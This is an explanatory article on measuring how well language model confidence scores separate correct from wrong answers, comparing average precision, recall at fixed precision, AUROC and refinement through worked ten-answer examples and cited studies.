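# Average precision and recall at fixed precision as measures of when a language model should answer or abstain

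## Confidence scores, abstention, and what precision and recall mean here

Average precision and recall at 90 percent precision measure how well a language model's confidence scores separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. A language model will usually answer a question whether or not its answer is right. Many systems therefore give each answer a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. The system can then withhold low-scoring answers and reply "I don't know", or pass the question to a person.

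Selective prediction means giving only the answers whose confidence score passes a threshold. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, trace the idea to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, describe a system with one function that turns a question into an answer, another that turns the question into a confidence score, and a threshold. The system answers if the score clears the threshold and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold means fewer answers, and if the scores are any good, a larger share of those answers will be correct.

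A model can also abstain without a threshold, by declining to answer, and developers can train it to do so. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested a training method called TruthRL, which rewards a model with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The share of questions the trained model answered barely changed when they retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, whereas an operator can move a threshold at any time. A model that only answers or declines also gives evaluators a single operating point and no ranking of its answers.

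### Where the scores come from

Confidence scores commonly come from four sources. The simplest is the probability the model assigned to the text of its own answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long. Second, the model can judge its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and used the probability it assigned to "True" as a score called P(True). Third, a model can state a percentage when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Fourth, the system can ask the model the same question many times and use the share of samples that agree on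 the most frequent answer.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 confidence-scoring methods, of which ten use token probabilities, thirteen use agreement among samples and four use what the model reports about itself. Other scores need their own training data. Zhang and colleagues relied most on one of these, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right. Scores don't have to be probabilities, because only their order matters in this section.

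### Accuracy, coverage, precision and recall

Precision and recall come from the study of search engines, where precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant documents that are retrieved. In selective prediction, precision is the share of the answers given that are correct, and recall is the share of the model's correct answers that it gives rather than withholds. Correct answers are therefore the positive class.

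Suppose a model faces N questions and gets M of them right when the system withholds nothing. At some threshold the system gives n answers, and k of those are correct. Then:

- accuracy is M / N, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly with nothing withheld;
- coverage is n / N, the share of all questions for which the system gives an answer;
- precision is k / n, the share of given answers that are correct;
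- recall is k / M, the share of the model's correct answers that the system gives.

Much of the literature calls precision "selective accuracy". *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses its complement, "selective risk", which is the error rate among the answers given. Neither precision nor coverage means much alone. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) points out that any system can reach an error rate of zero by never answering.

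The denominator of recall is M, not N, so recall is measured only over the answers the model got right. A model that answers one question in five correctly still has a recall of 100 percent if the system withholds nothing. High recall means that the threshold keeps most of the model's correct answers, however few there are.

The four quantities hang together. Since k = precision × n, and n = coverage × N, and M = accuracy × N, the N cancels when k is divided by M:

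recall = precision × coverage / accuracy

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) gives a real example in which a model answered 100 questions by a vote among four samples and got 62 right. A small statistical model produced the confidence score from seven easily computed signals, including the winning answer's share of the vote and the length of the output. Of the 50 most confident answers, 47 were correct. Precision is therefore 94 percent at 50 percent coverage, and recall is 0.94 × 0.50 / 0.62, or 76 percent, which matches 47 out of 62.

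Extending the cut to the top 75 answers adds only 6 correct ones, which lowers precision to 70.7 percent and raises recall to 85 percent. The last 25 answers contain the remaining 9 correct ones, so the bottom quarter of the ranking was, if anything, slightly more accurate than the quarter above it. The score seems to have identified safe answers well but failed to order the doubtful ones reliably, though the point about doubtful answers is a guess with only 25 answers in each group. The score was also fitted and cross-validated on the same 100 labels, and the paper recommends confirming the results on independent data.

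Recall also depends on the model's accuracy across all questions, so precision and coverage together do not determine it. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) reports a precision of 0.95 for a system that withheld 29.9 percent of its responses. Out of 1,000 questions, such a system would answer 701 and get about 666 right. Its recall could be anywhere from 69 percent, if all 299 withheld responses were correct, to 100 percent, if all of them were wrong. Calculating the actual figure requires grading the withheld responses.

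Zhang and colleagues give an example of how comparing models with different coverage can mislead. One model answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. The first model gives fewer wrong answers, at 0.05 percent of all questions against 8 percent, but also fewer right ones, at 4.95 percent against 72 percent. Neither comparison shows which model abstains better, since the second might also get 99 percent right on the 5 percent of questions where it is most confident.

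The identity also holds only when all four terms are computed over the same pool of answers. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) uses a formula of the same form, but averages precision and accuracy over question templates while computing coverage over individual questions. The result can be far from actual recall. For example, suppose a model gets all ten questions right on one template and all ten wrong on another, and the system gives one of the correct answers and all ten wrong ones. Precision and accuracy averaged over templates are both 0.5 and coverage is 11/20, so the formula gives 0.55, while actual recall is 0.1.

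### Ten answers in order

A small example makes the definitions easier to hold on to. A model has answered ten questions, and the answers stand in falling order of confidence, with C for correct and W for wrong:

C C C W C C W C W W

Six of the ten answers are correct, so accuracy is 60 percent. Each row of the table shows the result when the system gives every answer down to that rank and withholds the rest.

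| Rank | Answer | Correct so far | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 1 | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| 2 | C | 2 | 100% | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | C | 3 | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | W | 3 | 75% | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | C | 4 | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 6 | C | 5 | 83% | 83% | 60% |
| 7 | W | 5 | 71% | 83% | 70% |
| 8 | C | 6 | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| 9 | W | 6 | 67% | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | W | 6 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

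Recall never falls as we move down the ranking, since it rises by one sixth at each correct answer and doesn't change at a wrong one. Precision can fall or rise. It drops from 100 to 75 percent at the first error, then climbs to 83 percent over the next two answers. Lowering the threshold can therefore raise precision, so a stricter system is not always more reliable. At the bottom of the ranking, the system answers every question, so precision equals accuracy. At rank 6, the system has answered six questions out of ten, so coverage is 60 percent, the same as accuracy. The two cancel in the identity, which makes precision equal to recall.

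Average precision condenses the precision column into one number. A better-known summary of a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) uses AUROC because it has this plain meaning. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answers at ranks 1, 2 and 3 each rank above all four wrong ones, those at ranks 5 and 6 each rank above three, and the one at rank 8 ranks above two. That makes 20 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a fully reversed one has 0. Gu and Hopkins, who call the share of correctly ordered pairs "refinement", prove that random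 scores average 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy.

AUROC can be used to compare sources of confidence on the same model. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, did this with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The model's stated probability had an AUROC of 0.559, hardly better than chance, a version of P(True) had 0.596, and agreement among 16 samples had 0.825. The first two scores were almost entirely at the extremes and indicated near-certainty for right and wrong answers alike, so they were of little use for ranking answers. Measuring agreement this way requires running the model 16 times for every question.

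### The same words for the decision to abstain

Much of the literature on abstention uses precision and recall differently, to grade the decision to decline, with abstaining as the positive class. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines "abstention precision" as the share of abstentions that were right and "abstention recall" as the share of cases calling for abstention in which the system abstained.

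Applying this to the ten answers requires a rule for when abstaining is right. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives the natural rule that a system should abstain when its answer would be wrong. Cutting the list after rank 5 gives the following counts.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Given | 4 | 1 |
| Withheld | 2 | 3 |

Precision is 4/5, or 80 percent, and recall is 4/6, or 67 percent. Abstention precision is 3/5, or 60 percent, because three of the five withheld answers were wrong. Abstention recall is 3/4, or 75 percent, because the system withheld three of the four wrong answers. If the system gives only its three highest-ranked answers, recall falls to 50 percent and abstention recall rises to 100 percent. A system that never answers has perfect abstention recall and zero recall.

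The two vocabularies still describe one table of counts, and an equation in Zhang and colleagues' paper connects them. When the answers themselves stay the same, the error rate among given answers is

(1 − accuracy − (1 − coverage) × abstention precision) / coverage

For the cut after rank 5, the error rate among answered questions is (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) / 0.5, or 20 percent, which matches the precision of 80 percent. At fixed coverage, then, improving abstention precision is equivalent to improving precision. In their experiments, abstention precision, which they call "rejection precision", averaged 59 percent over nine combinations of model and dataset when the score was the raw probability of the answer, and 85 percent when the score was semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated samples differ in meaning.

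The correspondence depends on Feng and colleagues' rule, which not everyone follows. Wen and colleagues start from human labels that mark which questions call for abstention. So do Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) in *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One of their examples gives a dog's prescribed dose in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The right response is to abstain or ask for the weight, whatever the score on any particular answer. Suppose a labeller had marked all ten questions in the running example as answerable. Under the survey's formulas, all five abstentions would count as mistakes, and abstention precision and abstention recall would both be zero, even though the answers and the cut were the same.

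The documentation page *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* describes an F-score that readers may confuse with the usual F-score of precision and recall. It is the harmonic mean of the share of attempted questions answered correctly and the share of all questions answered correctly. The second share differs from recall because its denominator is all questions, not the model's correct answers. After rank 5, this F-score is 0.53, while the F-score of precision and recall is 0.73.

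*Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) treats wrong answers as the positive class and reports the false positive rate at a recall of at least 0.9. The running example has only four wrong answers, so reaching 0.9 requires catching all four, which means withholding every answer from rank 4 down. This also withholds three of the six correct answers, so the false positive rate is 50 percent. In the terms used for selective prediction, the same cutoff has 100 percent precision and 50 percent recall.

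## Average precision: how it is computed and which ranking mistakes it punishes

Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the correct answers. In the running example, C C C W C C W C W W, the correct answers are at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and precision at those ranks is 1, 1, 1, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/8. These six values add up to 5.383, so AP is 5.383/6 = 0.897.

The usual formula runs over every rank, not only those with correct answers:

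AP = Σ (R_k − R_(k−1)) P_k

Here k is a rank, P_k and R_k are the precision and recall when the system gives its top k answers, and R_0 is zero. The bracketed term is the rise in recall from one rank to the next, which is 1/M at each of the M correct answers and zero elsewhere, so the sum equals the same mean as before. The Python library scikit-learn uses this formula in its *average_precision_score* function.

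AP is 1 when every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. A wrong answer lowers precision at each correct answer below it, so the two wrong answers at ranks 9 and 10, with no correct answers below them, don't affect AP. Adding 100 more wrong answers at the bottom of the list would leave AP at 0.897. AUROC would rise from 0.833 to 0.994, because the added answers would form 600 new pairs, all in the right order.

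### From search engines to failure prediction

AP comes from document retrieval. A search engine returns a ranked list, assessors mark the relevant documents, and AP is high when those documents come early. Retrieval researchers compute AP for each query and average the results to get "mean average precision". Selective prediction has only one list, which ranks the answers to many different questions together.

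Computer vision researchers adopted AP for object detection, where a program marks objects in a picture and attaches a confidence to each detection. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a long-running competition, counted five detections of one object as one correct and four false. Until 2009 the organisers used an interpolated AP, which takes the highest precision available at or above each of several fixed levels of recall. From 2010 they applied the same rule at every data point. On the running example, the older method gives 0.909 with eleven recall levels from 0 to 1, the newer one gives 0.903, and AP without interpolation gives 0.897, so scores from the three methods are not quite comparable.

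In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) predicted a classifier's mistakes using the probability it gave to its chosen class as a confidence score. They graded this score by AUROC and by the area under the precision–recall curve. That curve plots precision against recall at every confidence threshold, and AP is a common estimate of the area under it.

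They reported the precision-recall area twice, once with correct classifications as the positive class and once with errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network misclassified 5 percent of the test images, and AUROC was 93 percent. The same ranking gave a precision-recall area of 100 percent, after rounding, with correct classifications as positives and 43 percent with errors as positives. Random scores would have given areas of about 95 and 5 percent, respectively, because the area depends on how common the positive class is.

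The approach applies to language models with little change. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes using uncertainty scores in the same way to detect a model's false answers.

### What each wrong answer costs

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, work out exactly how the two areas differ ("AUPRC" is the area under the precision–recall curve). Their first theorem writes both as averages over the positive cases, which here are the correct answers. For each correct answer, set the threshold at its score and find the false positive rate, which is the share of all the model's wrong answers that the system would give. Then:

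- AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)
- AUPRC = 1 − (1 − accuracy) × average of (false positive rate / coverage)

The second line follows from the definition of precision. The share of all questions that receive a wrong answer is (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate. Dividing this share by coverage gives the error rate among the answers given, which is 1 − precision. Averaging precision over the correct answers gives the area.

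The theorem concerns continuous scores, but the same sums work on a short list if coverage includes the correct answer itself.

| Rank of correct answer | Wrong answers above it | False positive rate | Coverage | Rate / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.417 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.625 |

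The false positive rates average 0.167, so AUROC is 1 − 0.167 = 0.833. The last column averages 0.257. Multiplying that by the 40 percent of answers that are wrong gives 0.103, so AP is 1 − 0.103 = 0.897.

The only difference between average precision and AUROC that depends on the ranking is that average precision divides by coverage, which McDermott and colleagues call the "firing rate". Coverage is small near the top of the list, so a false positive there counts for more. AUROC, in their summary, weighs all false positives equally.

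AUROC, like average precision, penalizes an error high in the ranking more than a low one, but it gives equal weight to every pair in which a wrong answer ranks above a correct one. In the running example, the error at rank 4 is above three correct answers (ranks 5, 6 and 8), and the error at rank 7 is above one (rank 8). Each of these four pairs lowers AUROC by 1/24, so the error at rank 4 lowers it three times as much as the error at rank 7.

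Each pair lowers AP by 1 / (M × rank of the correct answer), which comes to 0.033, 0.028, 0.021 and 0.021 for the four pairs. The error at rank 4 therefore lowers AP 3.9 times as much as the error at rank 7. AUROC also penalizes the error at rank 4 more, but by a smaller factor.

The gap becomes large when a wrong answer reaches the very top. Compare two rankings of six correct and four wrong answers:

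- W C C C C C C W W W
- C C C C W W W C C W

Each ranking has six misordered pairs, so AUROC is 0.75 for both. AP is 0.735 for the ranking that starts with an error and 0.882 for the other. An operator who wants no errors can let the model answer four questions under the second ranking and none under the first.

When positives are rarer, the two measures can put two rankings in opposite order. In *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, Davis and Goadrich (2006) constructed an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking had an AUROC of 0.813 and a precision–recall area of 0.514, while the other had a higher AUROC, 0.875, but a precision–recall area of 0.038. The first ranking put more than half of the positives near the top, and most of the precision–recall area comes from the low-recall end of the curve.

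### Swapping two neighbours

McDermott and colleagues define a "mistake" as a wrong answer ranked directly above a correct one, and repair it by swapping the two. This raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the mistake was. The second theorem in their paper states that the swap raises the precision–recall area more when the mistake was at a higher score.

The running example has two such mistakes, at ranks 4 and 5 and at ranks 7 and 8.

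| Ranking | AP | Gain in AP | AUROC | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C C W C C W C W W (original) | 0.897 | | 0.833 | |
| C C C C W C W C W W (ranks 4 and 5 exchanged) | 0.931 | 0.033 | 0.875 | 0.042 |
| C C C W C C C W W W (ranks 7 and 8 exchanged) | 0.915 | 0.018 | 0.875 | 0.042 |

Each exchange puts one more pair in order, which raises AUROC by 1/24. The upper exchange raises AP almost twice as much as the lower one. Each exchange changes only one precision value, which goes from 4/5 to 4/4 when the correct answer at rank 5 moves up to rank 4, and from 6/8 to 6/7 when the one at rank 8 moves up to rank 7.

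In general, suppose the wrong answer is at rank k, the correct one is at rank k + 1, and the top k + 1 answers contain c correct ones. Precision at the moved answer rises from c/(k + 1) to c/k, so the gain in AP is

c / (k × (k + 1) × M)

Repairs higher in the list usually gain more because the denominator grows quickly with rank. But c grows too, so for AP on a finite list the theorem's strict ordering can fail. In the ranking W W W W C C C C W C, which has five correct answers, exchanging ranks 4 and 5 raises AP by 1/(4 × 5 × 5), or 0.010, while exchanging ranks 9 and 10 raises it by 5/(9 × 10 × 5), or about 0.011.

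The published proof counts one fewer false positive at the repaired answer's threshold and weights that drop by the firing rate, but it omits that the firing rate also falls because the correct answer has moved up a place. This error matters little for a usable confidence score. An exception can occur only if precision, measured at the repaired answer, is higher at the lower mistake than at the upper one, which means the score performs badly on the very answers it rates highest.

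### When the top of the ranking is the part that matters

In selective prediction, a false positive is a wrong answer that the system gives, and a false negative is a correct answer that it withholds. McDermott and colleagues recommend using the area under the precision–recall curve when false positives are much worse than false negatives and fairness between groups is not a concern. Their example is choosing candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests. Only the highest-scoring molecules are tested, so errors among them waste money, while errors further down the ranking have no effect.

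Some abstaining systems are in the same position. A tool that drafts legal citations might do better to abstain on most questions than to invent a case. Its operator will set a high threshold, and the order of the answers below it doesn't matter. If such a system gives only the top four answers in the running example, swapping ranks 4 and 5 removes its one error, while swapping ranks 7 and 8 has no effect on the answers it gives.

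Now suppose the operator wants to keep every correct answer and withhold only the wrong ones ranked below them all. With the original ranking, the system must give eight answers, two of them wrong. Exchanging ranks 7 and 8 lets it stop after seven, with one wrong. Exchanging ranks 4 and 5 changes neither number, yet it raises AP almost twice as much. An assistant that answers 95 percent of questions and uses its score to catch the worst few is closer to this case, so a higher AP may give its operator little useful information.

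McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missed positives are the main concern, as in early cancer screening, and when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. In the second case, they argue, there is no basis for valuing correcting one ranking mistake over another, because the relative harm of different errors is unknown. That seems right for a general comparison of confidence scores, but AUROC's equal weighting is itself a choice, and few operators will care equally about every part of the ranking.

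An operator who works near full coverage can also compute AP with errors as the positive class and the least confident answer first. The running example then becomes W W C W C C W C C C, with an AP of 0.830. Swapping the original ranks 7 and 8 now raises AP by 0.063, while swapping ranks 4 and 5 raises it by 0.024, so this version gives more weight to mistakes near the bottom of the original ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel report both versions, which together emphasize mistakes at both ends of the ranking.

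The emphasis on the top of the list can also favour one group of cases over another. McDermott and colleagues' third theorem concerns two groups, one with far fewer positives than the other. If the scores for that group are perfectly calibrated, then as its positives become ever rarer, the single repair that most improves the precision–recall area will almost certainly involve only the other group. In question answering, the groups could be a hard topic and an easy one. Answers on the easy topic fill the top of the list, so sorting them better is the quickest way to raise AP.

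The experimental evidence is suggestive but fairly limited. In a simulation of two groups with positive rates of 5 and 1 percent, the researchers repeatedly shuffled nearby scores and kept the ordering with the best value of the chosen metric. Selecting by the precision–recall area improved the 5 percent group but lowered AUROC in the 1 percent group, while selecting by overall AUROC improved both. But each group had only 100 cases, so the 1 percent group would have had about one positive. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar positive rates, and the bias towards the group with more positives grew as the rates diverged (rank correlation 0.905).

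### Is it better when correct answers are rare?

Many papers instead justify AP by claiming that AUROC is misleading when one class is much rarer than the other. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for classifying rare cases, repeats this claim when describing its metrics and adds that the more common class may dominate AUROC.

Davis and Goadrich describe a real effect behind this. When negatives vastly outnumber positives, a large increase in the number of false positives barely changes the false positive rate but sharply lowers precision. Similarly, adding 100 wrong answers to the running example raised AUROC to 0.994 without improving the order of the original ten answers.

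McDermott and colleagues reply that this concerns how high the number looks, which is a separate matter from which of two models it favours. In their first theorem, the share of negatives enters only as a fixed multiplier on a given dataset. The weight on each false positive depends on where it falls in the ranking. The reason to prefer the precision–recall area is therefore that the top of the list matters more, and this can be true or false whatever the balance of the classes. (With language models the multiplier is fixed only while the answers stay the same, because a different model gets different questions right.)

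They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most cited source, with 144 citations, was Davis and Goadrich, who argue that precision–recall curves are more informative on heavily skewed data but never conclude that the area under the curve is the better number for choosing a model. The area combines results across all thresholds, so a reader cannot use it to examine only the thresholds of interest, as they could with the curve.

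Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reach a similar conclusion from medical statistics. They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and recommend it as one of four essentials to report, alongside a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome, and a measure of clinical usefulness. They object that the precision–recall area ignores true negatives, and so includes an unstated judgement about how much each kind of error matters.

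In selective prediction, true negatives are wrong answers that the system withholds. AP leaves them out, which is reasonable if an "I don't know" has no downside. But if a person has to deal with each withheld question, the number of true negatives matters a great deal, and AP is the same whether there are two of them at the bottom of the list or 102.

The rebuttal is sound, but when correct answers are rare, the top of the ranking is often important too. Coverage cannot exceed accuracy divided by precision, because recall cannot exceed 1. If a model gets 10 percent of questions right and 90 percent of the answers it gives must be correct, it can answer at most 11 percent of the questions. Such a model can answer only questions near the top of its ranking, so a metric that emphasises the top is sensible. For a model that gets 95 percent right, the usual argument from rarity does not apply,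 because most of its answers are correct.

*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of software that looks for a rare heart condition, gives both kinds of reason for using AP as its main metric. It chose AP partly because AP is more demanding when positives are scarce and partly because a screening tool operates at the top of the ranked list. The second reason would hold up against McDermott and colleagues' criticism if the tool refers only its highest-scoring patients. If the aim is to miss nobody, the threshold will be low and the second reason counts against AP. The study also reports AUROC.

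### Steps and straight lines

AP treats the precision–recall curve as a staircase, weighting each rise in recall by the precision at the threshold that achieves it. The trapezoidal rule, which people routinely use for AUROC, joins the points with straight lines instead. On the running example it gives 0.887, against 0.897 for AP.

For AUROC, it is correct to join two neighboring points with a straight line. Davis and Goadrich point out that a system can reach any point on that line by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the thresholds at its two ends. The same coin toss does not produce a straight line on a precision–recall plot, because the number of answers given, the denominator of precision, changes with the coin's weighting.

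They illustrate this with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. At one threshold the system gives 5 correct and 5 wrong answers, and at the next it gives 10 correct and 30 wrong. The second threshold therefore brings in 5 more correct answers and 25 more wrong ones, an average of 5 wrong for each correct. The last column below adds the values that a straight line would give.

| Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Recall | Actual precision | Straight line |
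|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.350 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Precision drops quickly at first and then levels off, so a straight line between two points overstates the precision that mixing their thresholds can achieve. The error can be very large when the points are far apart. In Davis and Goadrich's extreme case, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, a system has perfect precision at 2 percent recall and no other threshold short of accepting every item. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, while the correct interpolation gives 0.031 and the staircase gives about 0.03.

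scikit-learn's documentation accordingly warns that the trapezoidal method "can be too optimistic". In the running example, though, it gives the *lower* figure. Neighbouring thresholds there differ by a single answer, so there is no wide gap for a line to cut across. The difference arises where precision is climbing. Between ranks 4 and 5 it goes from 0.75 to 0.80, and AP counts this step at 0.80 while the trapezoid counts it at the midpoint, 0.775. Davis and Goadrich's curve, followed continuously, gives 0.888. These discrepancies are small and would shrink further on a list of thousands of answers with distinct scores.

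### Software that disagrees

Lists with many equal scores are different, because answers that share a score enter together and leave a wide gap between thresholds. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten programs that calculate the precision–recall area and estimated that more than 3,000 published studies had used them. The programs join the points by straight lines, by steps as in AP, or by one of two versions of the correct interpolation, one using a finite number of extra points and the other a continuous curve.

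They also found errors. Some programs draw straight lines across tied scores, and some always start the curve at perfect precision, even if the highest-scoring case is wrong. One breaks ties by the order of the cases in the input file, so rearranging the file can change the result. Most of the same programs gave identical AUROC values.

The researchers then ran all ten programs on four biological problems. In one, a classifier had to pick out a type of immune cell from 836,148 blood cells, and the programs returned six different areas for the same predictions, from 0.416 to 0.684. AP generally gave the lowest values, and joining the points with straight lines gave the highest. This was a severe test because the classifier only labelled each cell yes or no, leaving a single threshold between selecting nothing and selecting everything.

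The other three problems used entries from scientific competitions, and the choice of program changed the order of the competitors. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first in three of the calculations, tenth in four and last in seven. The values that two of the programs gave the teams had a correlation of −0.759. In a contest on gene regulation, one of the 29 entries ranked second with one program and twenty-fifth with another. On that problem, the step method and the two correct interpolations largely agreed, and the straight-line programs differed from them.

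Some confidence scores for language models can cause the same problem. Agreement among four samples, for instance, can take only a few values, so hundreds of answers may share a score. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to avoid straight-line interpolation and to state the program, its version and the method it uses. Naming the program is not enough, since scikit-learn can compute the area in two ways. Chen and colleagues found no conceptual fault in its AP calculation, but its trapezoidal method draws straight lines across ties and always starts the curve at perfect precision.

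## Why average precision rises with the model's accuracy

Random confidence scores give an average precision (AP) close to the model's accuracy. If a model gets 60 percent of its questions right and its scores are random, about 60 percent of the answers above any threshold will be correct, so its AP is about 0.60. A model that gets 90 percent right, also with random scores, has an AP of about 0.90, even though AUROC is about 0.5 for both models.

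McDermott and colleagues' formula gives the same result. Under a random ranking, the false positive rate equals coverage at every threshold, so their ratio is 1. The area is then 1 − (1 − accuracy), which is the accuracy.

*Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on finding pairs of film shots that join smoothly, uses a simulation to check that random scores give an average precision (AP) close to the share of positive items. The code gives random scores to 10,000 items and averages AP over 1,000 repetitions. The average is 0.20 when 20 percent of the items are positive and 0.80 when 80 percent are.

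### The exact value on a short list

On a short list, the average precision (AP) expected from a random ordering is noticeably higher than the accuracy. In *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, Bestgen (2015) lists all ten ways to order five documents, two of them relevant. AP ranges from 0.325 to 1, with a mean of 0.593, although only 40 percent of the documents are relevant.

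The gap arises because AP takes precision only at ranks that hold a correct answer, and that answer counts towards its own precision. A correct answer at rank 1 has a precision of 1 however poor the model is. The exact expectation for a list of n answers, R of them correct, takes three steps:

1. Under a random ranking, a given correct answer is equally likely to be at any rank i from 1 to n.
2. Each of the i − 1 answers above it is correct with probability (R − 1)/(n − 1), since R − 1 correct answers remain among the other n − 1. The expected precision at rank i is therefore [1 + (i − 1)(R − 1)/(n − 1)] / i.
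3. Averaging this over all n ranks gives

expected AP = (1/n) [H_n + (R − 1)(n − H_n)/(n − 1)]

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, prove a more general version for recommendation lists that stop at rank k, and setting k to the full length of the list gives this formula.

Subtracting the accuracy, R/n, leaves a simple expression for the gap:

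expected AP − accuracy = (1 − accuracy)(H_n − 1)/(n − 1)

| Number of answers | Chance AP at 10% accuracy | at 60% | at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.293 | 0.686 | 0.921 |
| 100 | 0.138 | 0.617 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 0.106 | 0.603 | 0.901 |

The gap is largest when the list is short and correct answers are rare. Bestgen found that it was below 0.01 for every tested proportion once the list had 600 items. The expression above gives the same bound, since (H_600 − 1)/599 is just under 0.01. Accuracy is therefore a good enough chance level for most language model benchmarks, but a poor one for a benchmark split into topics of 20 or 30 questions each.

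The running example, C C C W C C W C W W, has an AP of 0.897. Random scores on the same ten answers would average an AP of 0.686, so 0.897 is only about two thirds of the way from chance to a perfect 1.

### Two rankings with almost the same area

Gu and Hopkins use two models that each answer ten questions to show how average precision can mislead when reported alone. One model gets six right and the other gets nine.

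| | 60 percent model | 90 percent model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, most confident first | C C C C W W W C W C | C C W C C C C C C C |
| Area in their paper | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| Their average for random scores | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| AP | 0.871 | 0.878 |
| Exact chance level of AP | 0.686 | 0.921 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 7 of 24 | 7 of 9 |

The two areas are almost equal, but the 60 percent model's ranking is well above its chance level and the 90 percent model's ranking is below its own. The 90 percent model made only one mistake, which its confidence score ranked third from the top. Seven of the ten possible positions for that mistake would have given a higher AP.

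Their areas are measured under straight lines joining the points of the precision–recall curve, so they differ a little from the AP figures. The averages of 0.64 and 0.91 for random scores come from 200 sets of scores for each model and use the same straight lines, so they are not directly comparable with the exact values of 0.686 and 0.921. Both methods lead to the same conclusion.

High accuracy also limits how low AP can go. If the 90 percent model's single error ranked first, the worst possible position, its AP would still be 0.786. The worst possible AP for the 60 percent model is 0.436, and even its average AP with random scores is below 0.786.

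Ten answers are enough to illustrate the problem but too few to judge a real confidence score. A random score would put seven or fewer of the 24 pairs in the wrong order about 18 percent of the time. It would rank the 90 percent model's one error in the top three 30 percent of the time.

### Refinement

Gu and Hopkins considered rescaling the area by its worst possible value but chose to count misordered pairs instead. Xin and colleagues had already proposed, in 2021, dividing the number of misordered pairs by the square of the number of answers. That measure is 7/100 for both models, so it has the same weakness as the area.

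Their remedy is to divide by the number of pairs that could have been misordered. With c correct answers out of n, there are c(n − c) pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and

refinement = 1 − misordered pairs / [c(n − c)]

Refinement is 1 − 7/24, or 0.71, for the 60 percent model and 1 − 7/9, or 0.22, for the 90 percent model. A random score has an average refinement of 0.5 at any accuracy, so readers can tell from refinement alone whether a ranking is better or worse than chance.

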